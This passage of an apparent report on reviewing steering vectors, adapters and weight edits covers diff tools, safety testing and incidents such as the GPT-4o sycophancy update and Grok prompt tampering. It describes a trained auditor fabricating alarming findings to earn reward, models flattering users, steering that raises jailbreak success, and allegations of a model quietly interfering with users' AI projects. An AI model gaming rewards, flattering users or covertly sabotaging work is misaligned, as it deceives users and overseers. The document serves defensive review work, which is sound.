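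Some false alarms come from the way a tool measures differences. A crosscoder, for example, learns a shared dictionary of features for rebuilding the activations of two models. Each feature has one vector for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. If their lengths are a and b, the ratio a/(a + b) is about 0.5 for a feature that both models use and close to zero for one that only the fine-tuned model uses. Many crosscoders have a penalty that favours short vectors. If the base model uses a feature only weakly, the penalty can shrink the base model's vector almost to nothing, so the feature looks new even though the base model already had it.

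Kassem and colleagues avoid this penalty by limiting how many features can be active instead. They also address the opposite error, missing a real change. A narrow change affects few activations, so an ordinary crosscoder can rebuild almost everything well without representing it. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ and trains it directly on the differences between the two models' activations. On ten models with planted behaviours, it found features that strengthened or weakened the behaviour when the researchers used them for steering. This test is a good safeguard against false alarms, because a feature with an alarming label but no effect would fail it. However, the method needs a lot of training data, about 200 million tokens for each comparison. Repeating a comparison may also give a different list of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*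 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes instability between training runs among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, on which crosscoders build.

An automated auditor can also learn to raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor according to how concerning its findings were, and it learned to make up alarming ones. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, but still needed to include harmless models in the training to keep false positives low. The models used in training had instructions hidden in the system prompt rather than modified weights, but the same risk applies to any interpretive tool. A team should therefore try a new tool on adapters it knows to be clean before relying on it.

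Written explanations need checking even when they are helpful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their explanations of activations usually get the general theme right but sometimes contain false details, such as the name of a king who isn't in the text. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations suggested that it believed the user's first language was Russian. The researchers used this as a lead and searched the training data for evidence, where they found faulty examples that paired English prompts with answers in other languages.

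### Which diff suits which modification

| Modification | Numeric diff | Behavioural diff | Interpretive diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Compare the manifests, then the vectors' lengths and directions | Run every approved coefficient, and the model without steering | Use only for leads |
| Adapter | Compare the products BA, including the scale | Run the base with the old adapter, the new one and neither | Use an interpreter trained for the same base, or compare neurons |
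| Weight edit | Check which tensors changed, and their singular values | Run the old and new files, including on subjects the edit should not affect | Compare neurons in and after the edited layers |

For a steering vector, a reviewer has to rely mainly on the behavioural diff. The vector doesn't change the model's weights, so a numeric diff of them is zero everywhere and an interpreter trained on weight changes has no input. Comparing two steering vectors is easy, but a reviewer should be wary of relying on the result, because Hewitt's vector produces different tasks at different coefficients.

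Adapters suit all three kinds of diff. An operator can detach one and run the same prompts with and without it, and researchers developed most interpretive tools on adapters. A direct weight edit often affects only a few matrices, so a numeric diff can narrow the search before anyone runs a more demanding method. Once a team has merged an adapter into the base model, it should use the methods for weight edits.

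The numeric diff should come first, because it takes minutes and can expose a change outside the approved scope. The team can then run the behavioural diff and use an interpretive tool to suggest further prompts. If the tool links an adapter to basketball, a reviewer can write 200 questions about sport and run both versions on them. A false alarm then leads to one extra test instead of blocking a good adapter. But normal answers don't rule out the tool's finding, because the behaviour may depend on a trigger that nobody has found.

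## What should be tested before a change is approved?

A diff can help a reviewer work out what changed, but deciding whether the new version is good enough to release also requires testing. The obvious test is whether the change has its intended effect. A steering vector for concise answers should make answers shorter, and an edit that corrects a fact should make the model give the corrected fact. Steering vectors, adapters and weight edits can all pass this test and still make the model worse in other ways.

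### Side effects of steering

In its 2024 study of feature steering, Anthropic measured which political statements Claude 3 Sonnet preferred. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion choices by 50% and of anti-immigration choices by 21.6%. Turning up a feature for immigration itself changed the share of anti-immigration choices by only 3.9%. These effects occurred at steering strengths that left most of the model's accuracy intact. A team that tested each feature only on its own subject would have missed the abortion feature's larger effect on immigration choices.

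In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects more systematically. They steered three open models toward about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another language model score the answers for 67 behaviours. Each vector had about 22 to 33 side effects on average, depending on the model. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas random directions moved scores by about 0.007 points.

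A reviewer can't infer a vector's side effects from tests of related vectors. Steering a small Gemma model toward thoroughness made it disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in the side effects. A short test of answer length, depth of explanation and initiative should therefore catch many of them. But about half of the significant side effects stayed much the same after the researchers removed this pattern from the data, so a short test can't replace a broad one.

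*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No activation-steering method had a stronger intended effect than a prompt written by a language model without causing more side effects overall. A reviewer should therefore ask for a comparison with a prompt, and has a good reason to reject a vector if the prompt achieves the intended effect with fewer side effects.

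The researchers prepared the vectors for English and also tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect often carried over to the other languages, but the side effects tended to get worse, with answers becoming less fluent and less relevant to the request. A team that tests only in English could approve a vector that works badly for many customers.

### Steering and safety

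Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness, which have no obvious connection to refusing harmful requests. They sent harmful requests, both alone and with two simple jailbreaks, to six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer) by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

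In one example, an unsteered Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 4% of harmful requests. Steering it toward self-awareness raised the rate to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. Without a jailbreak, most changes in the rate were below 15 points, so a safety test that omits jailbreaks can seriously understate the risk.

Safety tests should include harmless requests as well as attacks, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. One vector lowered the attack success rate but also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

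Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that vectors derived from narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code, made models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In tests of six open models on two sets of harmful requests, the steered models gave coherent harmful answers to between 11% and 62% of the requests, compared with at most 4.3% for the unsteered models. Vectors derived from secure examples had no comparable effect, so a reviewer should look at a vector's source data as well as its test scores.

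They also varied the steering strength on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The rate of coherent harmful answers was 0.3% at a low strength, 37% at a medium strength and 0% at a high one. Only four of the 313 answers at the high strength were coherent enough to count, so the 0% rate is not evidence that this setting was safe. A team that tested only the low and high strengths would have found almost no harmful answers. A straight line fitted through all three results slopes slightly downward, which would wrongly suggest that stronger steering makes the model safer.

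Two of the researchers behind the study of openness and self-awareness later found that much of the harm is avoidable. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, remove one component from a finished steering vector:

v* = v − (r·v)r

Here r is a vector of length one, and r·v measures how much of v points along r. If v is (3, 4) and r is (0, 1), the corrected vector is (3, 0). An optimisation procedure searches for the r whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests, but it must also keep the steering effect close to the original and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests.

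The table gives the average attack success rate for three behaviours and seven attack scenarios, including a plain harmful request. It also includes a simpler correction, which removes a standard "refusal direction" that other researchers had identified.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Standard direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
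| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors' steering effect averaged 105% of the original on the smaller Qwen model, 88% on the larger one and 113% on Llama. Refusals of harmless requests rose by about four points at most. The improvement also carried over to three kinds of attack that were not used in the optimisation.

This is good evidence that steering doesn't have to make a model less safe. It is less clear how well the method works for other behaviours, because the main experiments cover only the three that were easiest to steer. A corrected vector is also a new version, so it needs its own tests. On the larger Qwen model, positive steering kept only about 75% of its effect, which might be too little for some uses.

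A quick check of a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction can't replace the safety test. Li and colleagues found that, in five of their six models, this similarity predicted the vector's effect on one kind of jailbreak very well. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between the similarity and the measured effect on refusals. The two studies used different prompts and measured different outcomes, so both results may be right. But the published statistics suggest that the jailbreak result is based on only about nine vectors per model, which is too few to justify skipping the test.

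### Weight edits that accumulate

A team that corrects facts by editing weights may make hundreds of edits, and a later edit can partly undo an earlier one. Suppose a model multiplies two input numbers by two weights and adds the results, and the weights start at (0, 0). The first edit should make the input (1, 0) produce 1, and the smallest change that does this sets the weights to (1, 0). The second edit should make the input (1, 1) produce 0. The smallest change that does this sets the weights to (0.5, −0.5), so the first input now produces 0.5 instead of 1. Solving for both edits together would have given the weights (1, −1), which produce the correct output for both inputs.

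In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits, one at a time, to each of four open models. Methods that ignore earlier edits typically degraded after a few hundred. Methods that account for them often lasted for thousands but could still fail. The researchers' own method, which aims to match the result of solving for all the edits together, still worked after 10,000.

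They also derived upper limits on the size of the edited weights after t edits:

| Method | Upper limit on the size |
|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | original size + a·t |
| Takes account of earlier edits | original size + b(1 + log t) |
| Matches solving for all edits together | original size + b |

Here a and b are constants. From 100 to 10,000 edits, the added term grows a hundredfold in the first row, by a factor of about 1.8 in the second and not at all in the third. These limits assume that the quantities behind a and b stay bounded, which may not be true when a model is close to collapse. With one method, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy on a language test dropped. Measuring the size of the weights takes little compute, so a team can do it after every edit and treat a sudden rise as a warning.

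A test of general ability can miss narrower damage. After 10,000 edits with the researchers' method, Qwen3-8B scored 70.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 72.5% after 1,000. Yet its score for preserving answers to unrelated prompts was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. The results table omits the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much editing contributed to these low scores.

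*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) also reports that older methods tend to reduce a model's general abilities as edits accumulate. But Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *More Edits, More Stable* that three editing methods largely preserved a Llama model's language skills through 30,000 edits. All three rescale each new edit using running statistics from earlier ones. With this technique, early edits can even make later ones more successful.

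Ma and colleagues' results also show why a team should test an editing method on its own kind of data. After about 20,000 edits to the same Llama model, the AlphaEdit method had a success rate of 86% on one set of facts and 6% on another.

Reviewers should compare each new version with the original model as well as with the previous version. If every edit lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, no practical test would detect a single drop, so each edit would pass when compared with the version before it, but after 200 edits the model would have lost ten points.

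Later training can also remove an edit. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) tested this in 254 configurations and found that edits generally decay substantially. In the worst case, about 25% of the successful edits stopped working. Training only the unedited layers caused more decay than training all of them, so freezing the edited layers didn't protect the edits. A team that fine-tunes an edited model should therefore rerun the test for every edit it still needs.

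### An adapter that tests well and then fails

An adapter can pass every test at release and still be a poor starting point for more training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained three adapters for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The first was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 solutions once each. The third was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, but with a new solution each time a problem came up. Sheikh then continued training all three on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics.

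| Training for the first adapter | Accuracy before further training | After one pass through the instructions | After 20 updates at triple the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few solutions, repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| Many solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Few problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The last two columns are separate experiments that start from the same adapters. After ordinary instruction training, the adapter with repeated solutions lost 9.6 points more than the once-trained adapter. The adapter with new solutions to the same problems lost nothing, so the loss came from repeating solutions rather than from having few problems.

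Sheikh offers a partial explanation. When training changes an adapter's matrices by ΔB and ΔA, the product BA changes by about B·ΔA + ΔB·A. The larger B is, the further the same step in A moves the model's weights. Repetition made the adapter's matrices larger, and later updates moved its weights 1.6 times as far as they moved the once-trained adapter's. Sheikh has not shown that this causes the loss.

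The operator can avoid some of the damage by merging the adapter and training a new one on top. Ordinary instruction training then did the model no harm, but the harsher training still lowered its score by 9.4 points more than it lowered the once-trained model's. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the reasoning ability, which suggests the ability was still there.

The direction of the effect was consistent, but its size under the harsher training varied from 12.6 to 61.1 points across sets of repeated solutions. Nothing that Sheikh measured before the further training predicted its size. Most of the experiments concern mathematics that the base model could already do, so the figures may not apply to an adapter that teaches a new skill.

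If colleagues or customers may continue training an adapter, the team should first train a copy a little further on unrelated data and repeat the tests. If the adapter will only be served, the team can skip this step and mark the revision "serve only" in the registry. The record should also include how many times each training text was used, because this can't be inferred from the final accuracy.

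### A review procedure

These results support most of the following procedure:

| Step | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Target test | Measures the intended effect and compares it with a prompt | Yang and colleagues |
| Capability test | Tests other skills against both the previous version and the original model | Ong and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Safety test | Sends harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, and harmless requests | Li and colleagues; Li and Kasneci |
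| Coefficient sweep | Tests every strength on offer, and some above and below | Cao and colleagues |
| Combination test | Repeats the main tests on the exact configuration that will run | *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* |
| Further-training test | Trains a copy of the adapter on unrelated data, if others may train it later | Sheikh |
| Independent approval | Has someone other than the author decide | Software practice |

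The coefficient sweep applies mainly to steering vectors, but adapters and some weight edits also have an adjustable strength. The combination test matters because effects don't simply add up. For example, Hewitt's two vectors together produced an unrelated third behaviour. The combination test should use the same compression, serving software and system prompt as the live service.

The team should write down the pass marks before it runs the tests, or it may be tempted to excuse a bad result. For a steering vector, the team might require answers to be at least 20% shorter, with accuracy falling by no more than one point. Sheikh registered 70 predictions before the original experiments, and 17 of them were wrong.

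The safety test needs enough requests to detect a plausible change. Suppose both versions answer the same 100 requests, and the new version adds four unsafe answers and fixes none. A split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. With 1,000 requests and the same rates, the new version would add 40 unsafe answers and fix none, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

Independent approval has the weakest support, because none of these studies tests whether a second person catches more faulty modifications. The practice comes from software development, where colleagues commonly review changes before release. One reason to adopt it here is that an author who tunes a vector on a set of prompts will probably get a misleadingly high score on those prompts, a risk Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. The approver should therefore keep some test prompts that the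 author has never seen.

The approver also needs the authority to stop a release that has passed every test, because tests cover only the problems that somebody thought of. OpenAI discovered this with a sycophantic model in 2025.

### Would testing make these methods too slow?

Much of the appeal of a steering vector is that an engineer can compute it in minutes, without waiting for a new model. If each vector needs a week of tests, the team might as well fine-tune the model or change the prompt.

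Testing one vector takes little computation. Ong and colleagues generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths, for a total of 1,920 answers per vector. Scoring each answer for 67 behaviours takes about 129,000 judgements. If the team's servers produced 20 answers or judgements a second, the whole test would take less than two hours.

The objection is stronger when a team makes many vectors. At that rate, testing the 160 steered models in Ramp's search would take about 12 days, and reading the results would take longer still. But most of those models were never meant for release. A team can use quick tests while it experiments and save the full tests for the few versions it wants to deploy. It can also match the testing to the harm that a bad change could do:

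| Tier | Typical changes | Requirements before release | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal trial without access to real systems; return to an approved configuration | Short automatic tests and a log entry | 300 |
| Medium | New modification for a small group of customers; new strength for an approved vector | Every applicable test, and approval by a second person | 3,000 |
| High | Release to all customers; change to an agent that can act on its own; any modification of unknown origin | More extensive tests, two approvers and a gradual release | 30,000 |

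If a test produces no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the true failure rate of about 1% in the low tier, 0.1% in the medium tier and 0.01% in the high tier. The three prompt numbers are suggestions, and a company should choose its own based on its traffic and the potential harm.

The tier should depend on who could be affected and what the model can do. A bad result in the short tests should move the change up a tier. A long series of small edits should also move up a tier, because together they can do damage that no single review would catch.

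There are already some ways to save time on testing. Yang and colleagues ran their less demanding tests on all 500 concepts and the more demanding ones, including the jailbreak test, on only 50. Ong and colleagues developed a way to forecast side effects without generating steered answers. For the side effects it flagged as major, it correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken the behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. A team could use such a forecast to decide what to test first, but it is wrong too often to justify leaving a test out.

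A service like Steer offers too many concepts for a person to easily approve each vector. Its operator could instead approve the method for making vectors, including the permitted layers, strengths and kinds of source text, and run automatic capability and safety tests on every vector. People would then review a sample and any vector with unusual scores. This gives less assurance than individual approval, because two vectors made by the same method can behave very differently.

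In an emergency, such as an attack on a live service, an operator may need to deploy a vector within minutes. The operator could run the short tests, release the vector so that it expires automatically after, say, 24 hours, and complete the other tests before renewing it. The short tests must include jailbreaks, since a vector that stops one attack may make another easier.

The tiers are a proposal, and no experiment shows that their boundaries are right. A company can check them by running the full tests on a random 5% of its low-tier changes. If several of those changes fail, the low tier is too broad or its short tests are too weak.

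## What do past incidents show about review and rollback?

Several large AI companies have publicly explained how a change made their service worse. The changes involved retrained models, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to a model), product settings or serving software. None of the incidents below is a published failure of a steering vector or a surgical weight edit, so the lessons apply to the modifications discussed here by analogy.

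### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

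OpenAI normally tests many small training changes separately, combines the promising ones into one model and evaluates the result. This update included changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

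OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of its deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on such a test. A team would make the same mistake if it tuned a steering vector to raise customer ratings and then approved it because ratings rose.

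OpenAI could roll back because it still had the old model. But it had no measurements of sycophancy in the old and new versions to quantify what made the testers uneasy. A written record of the testers' doubts, who overruled them and on what evidence would also have helped, because the staff watching the rollout would have known what to look for.

OpenAI did not specify in either of its two statements whether it also restored the old system prompt. In the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it planned to refine its system prompts to discourage sycophancy. Users may therefore have had a different configuration on 30 April than on 23 April, even though the model was the same.

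### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other evaluations and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It admitted that it had said too little about the update in its release notes, and promised to announce even subtle changes, with their known limitations.

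OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives some evidence of how behaviour review worked a year later. It reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked for it to be included in the investigation. OpenAI didn't find the increase alarming at the time, but it investigated again when the word became more common after GPT-5.4.

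This time OpenAI broke the figures down by personality setting. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that of all other responses. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own outputs as training data.

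OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

The hands-on testers evidently had a way to be heard, and OpenAI published a candid explanation. But the company used a prompt to address a known quirk, and the goblin quirk was too harmless to test the promise to block a launch. A better test would be a launch that OpenAI stopped because of a tester's doubts despite good metrics, but companies have little reason to publicise such a case.

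The goblin incident also shows why lineage records have to track what was later trained on a model's outputs, as well as what the model itself was trained on. After OpenAI identified the reward, it needed to know which later models had trained on outputs shaped by that reward. A team that withdraws a faulty adapter has the same problem if colleagues have already used answers generated with it to train another adapter or compute a steering vector.

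### Grok's prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the Grok chatbot on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a picture of a dog. xAI's statement, printed by VentureBeat, blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. "PST" and admitted that somebody had circumvented the code review process. California is on daylight time in May, so the change happened at 10:15 or 11:15 UTC, depending on whether xAI meant the label literally. An audit trail should use UTC.

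The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler with first documenting the behaviour, on the day of the change. xAI restored the previous prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) dates the reversal announcement to Thursday, 15 May, so the change was live for less than two days.

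xAI had a review rule, but its systems accepted a prompt that had not gone through review. If the server had required an approval record matching the hash of each new prompt, it would have refused this one. The same check would work for a steering configuration or an adapter, as long as the person deploying the change can't also write the approval.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

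Publishing the prompts let outsiders look for causes. Newsday found an instruction telling Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and should not blindly defer to mainstream authority. Grok had just cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that such instructions might be responsible, but xAI did not confirm this.

However, a public prompt can't reveal every cause of a model's behavior. The Decoder reports that after xAI removed the February instructions, Grok still gave softened answers about Musk and Donald Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected fine-tuning or adjusted output probabilities. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked for openness about such controls too.

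The new measures did not prevent a worse failure in July. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed the public instructions to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code brought obsolete instructions back into use. Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

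Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relays xAI's account. Staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and removed parts of the instructions experimentally until they found the lines responsible. One was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so it echoed extremists. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m., at least three hours after staff noticed the problem. xAI then deleted the obsolete code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

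A prompt in a public repository is only part of what the model receives, since other code can add to it. xAI needed to record the full text assembled for each request, or its hash. An engineer comparing the hashes from 10 p.m. and midnight on 7 July would have known at once that Grok's instructions had changed. For a steering vector, the equivalent record is the configuration after any overrides.

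### When several changes overlap

In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Live | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to cut delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the answers less intelligent |
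| Old reasoning cleared when a user returned to an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it again at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
| System prompt limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | A later test measured a 3% drop |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. The dates in the table narrow the possible causes of a complaint. One from 10 March could involve only the effort setting, while one from 1 April might involve the setting, the bug or both.

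The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. It later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had access to the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

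Weeks of internal testing had not revealed the damage from the length limit. Anthropic discovered it only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests. It restored the earlier prompt and effort setting, but fixed the bug in a new release. The company now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and has built tools that make those changes easier to audit. For changes that might make the model less capable, it promised gradual rollouts and a waiting period.

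Customers also had useful records. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. Anthropic's explanation does not confirm every finding, but the symptoms match closely. Customers can use session files to establish when behaviour changed, but not which of Anthropic's changes was responsible.

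OpenAI had a harder time with similar complaints about Codex in autumn 2025. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found no single large cause. It removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn a piece of code on or off) and was removing 80 more. Sixty independent switches would allow 2⁶⁰ configurations, more than a billion billion. Nobody can test them all, so the only practical way to know which configuration a customer had is to log the switch settings for each request.

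The team improved its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. It found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and removed that hardware from service. It also found a token-selection bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The engineers then compared the raw tokens sent to the model across several months of software versions, which few teams could do because few keep the exact input. They found two extra newline characters, which they judged harmless.

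Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its status page, records one bug that degraded some Claude Sonnet 4 answers from 5 August to 4 September and another that affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it isolate the bugs. Three days after listing the affected models, it added Opus 3 to the list. A record of the serving path for each request would have let the company look up which models the second bug had affected.

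### Which model answered?

In August 2026, some ChatGPT subscribers who had selected GPT-5.6 received answers from GPT-5.5-mini, a weaker model. A subscriber reports in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, that OpenAI acknowledged and fixed a fault that had moved about 3% of Pro and Thinking turns to GPT-5.5-mini.

Users found direct evidence of model switching in the data that ChatGPT's server sent to their browsers. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, one user posted the identifier of a request from 23 August. The requested model was "gpt-5-6-thinking", but the resolved model was "gpt-5-5-mini", and the user saw no notice of a switch. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a subscriber complained that the interface still displayed "5.6 Sol used" under answers from the small model.

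Users reported that the trouble began on 19 or 20 August, and the one who posted the request identifier saw normal routing return on the 26th, so the fault lasted about a week. Dates reported by users are less reliable than a company's own. Some of these users had also received warnings about suspicious account activity, and may have been restricted to the small model for that reason instead.

In this case, OpenAI's server recorded both the model requested and the model that answered, but the product did not display this record. A simple alarm could have compared the two fields and counted unexplained differences. A server with adapters should make the same comparison, since it may silently fall back to the base model. It should also count the differences for each customer, because an average of 3% can hide a few customers who get the wrong model every time.

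The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 is the incident most relevant to steering, since it may have used steering vectors. But it was a deliberate policy, and the public learned of it from the system card rather than from bad answers. Goldman describes a backlash within hours of the launch. Without the card, users might have taken much longer to find the safeguard, because Anthropic expected it to affect very little traffic.

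Anthropic replaced the original description when it revised the card, so readers now have to rely on copies such as Willison's. Anthropic could have kept both texts, with the dates each applied.

The episode also made later complaints harder to settle. In September Anthropic promised that Claude Opus 5.5 would openly pass certain requests about building frontier models to Opus 5, and its support page says each such answer names the model that gave it. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reports that in late November some users still accused Claude of quietly interfering with their AI projects, which nobody has confirmed. The label would not settle the matter, because a steering vector or an adapter can change a model's answers while the name stays correct. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies should take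 guarantees about what runs when a model is used as seriously as their published specifications of how it should behave. Including a configuration hash in each response would be a start, though customers would still have to trust the company to report it honestly.

### How long detection and recovery took

Ordinary outages are a useful comparison. On 14 July 2026, a change to web traffic routing overloaded part of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) reports that reverting the change restored service after about 40 minutes.

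| Incident | Main signal | Time live |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT traffic routing, July 2026 | Errors and timeouts | About 40 minutes |
| Grok's obsolete instructions, July 2025 | Offensive public posts | 16 hours |
| Grok's unauthorised prompt, May 2025 | Users and reporters | Less than two days |
| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | Broader tests during an investigation | 4 days |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Early use and feedback | Up to 5 days |
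| GPT-5.6 routing, August 2026 | Users, some with server data | About a week |
| Claude Code reasoning bug, 2026 | User reports | 15 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 fault, 2025 | User reports | 30 days |

The sample is small and includes only publicly discussed incidents, so it probably leaves out those that took longest to detect. Even so, the outage was detected much faster than the other incidents. Server errors trigger alarms, whereas a slightly worse answer looks like a normal one. The quickest detections of bad behaviour involved a chatbot that posted outrageous things in public.

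For the subtler faults, finding the problem took longer than reversing it. The GPT-4o update spread for three days while OpenAI became convinced that something was wrong, and restoring the model then took a day. Anthropic could revert the length limit as soon as a test exposed the problem. A company that wants to shorten such incidents should therefore improve detection before speeding up rollback.

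A rollback can also fail after it seems to have worked. On 25 July 2026, a configuration update at OpenAI stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, which disrupted ChatGPT, the API and Codex for about 51 minutes. Engineers rolled the update back, but a bug in the deployment system prevented them from properly blocking the faulty configuration, and an automated deployment applied it again (OpenAI, 2026). The second disruption lasted about 34 minutes.

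Many deployment systems keep a description of what should be running and regularly correct the servers to match. If an engineer detaches a harmful adapter from a server but leaves it in that description, the system may reattach it. The rollback record should therefore list both the restored revision and the one the operator has forbidden, and somebody should confirm that the next automatic deployment keeps the restored revision and leaves out the forbidden one.

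### What carries over to modifications

The GPT-4o lesson about combined changes applies directly here, and a team can act on it with less work than OpenAI could. To find which training change caused the sycophancy, OpenAI might have had to retrain the model without each one. A team running four separate modifications can switch them off one at a time and test the results, which takes five runs, including one with all four on. This won't reveal every interaction, since four modifications have 16 combinations, but it would catch a fault that disappears when any one of them is off.

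xAI's search for the guilty lines carries over less well. Its engineers could read the instruction about matching a post's tone and understand why it was dangerous. A reviewer can't read a steering vector that way, so switching it off may identify it as the cause without explaining what went wrong.

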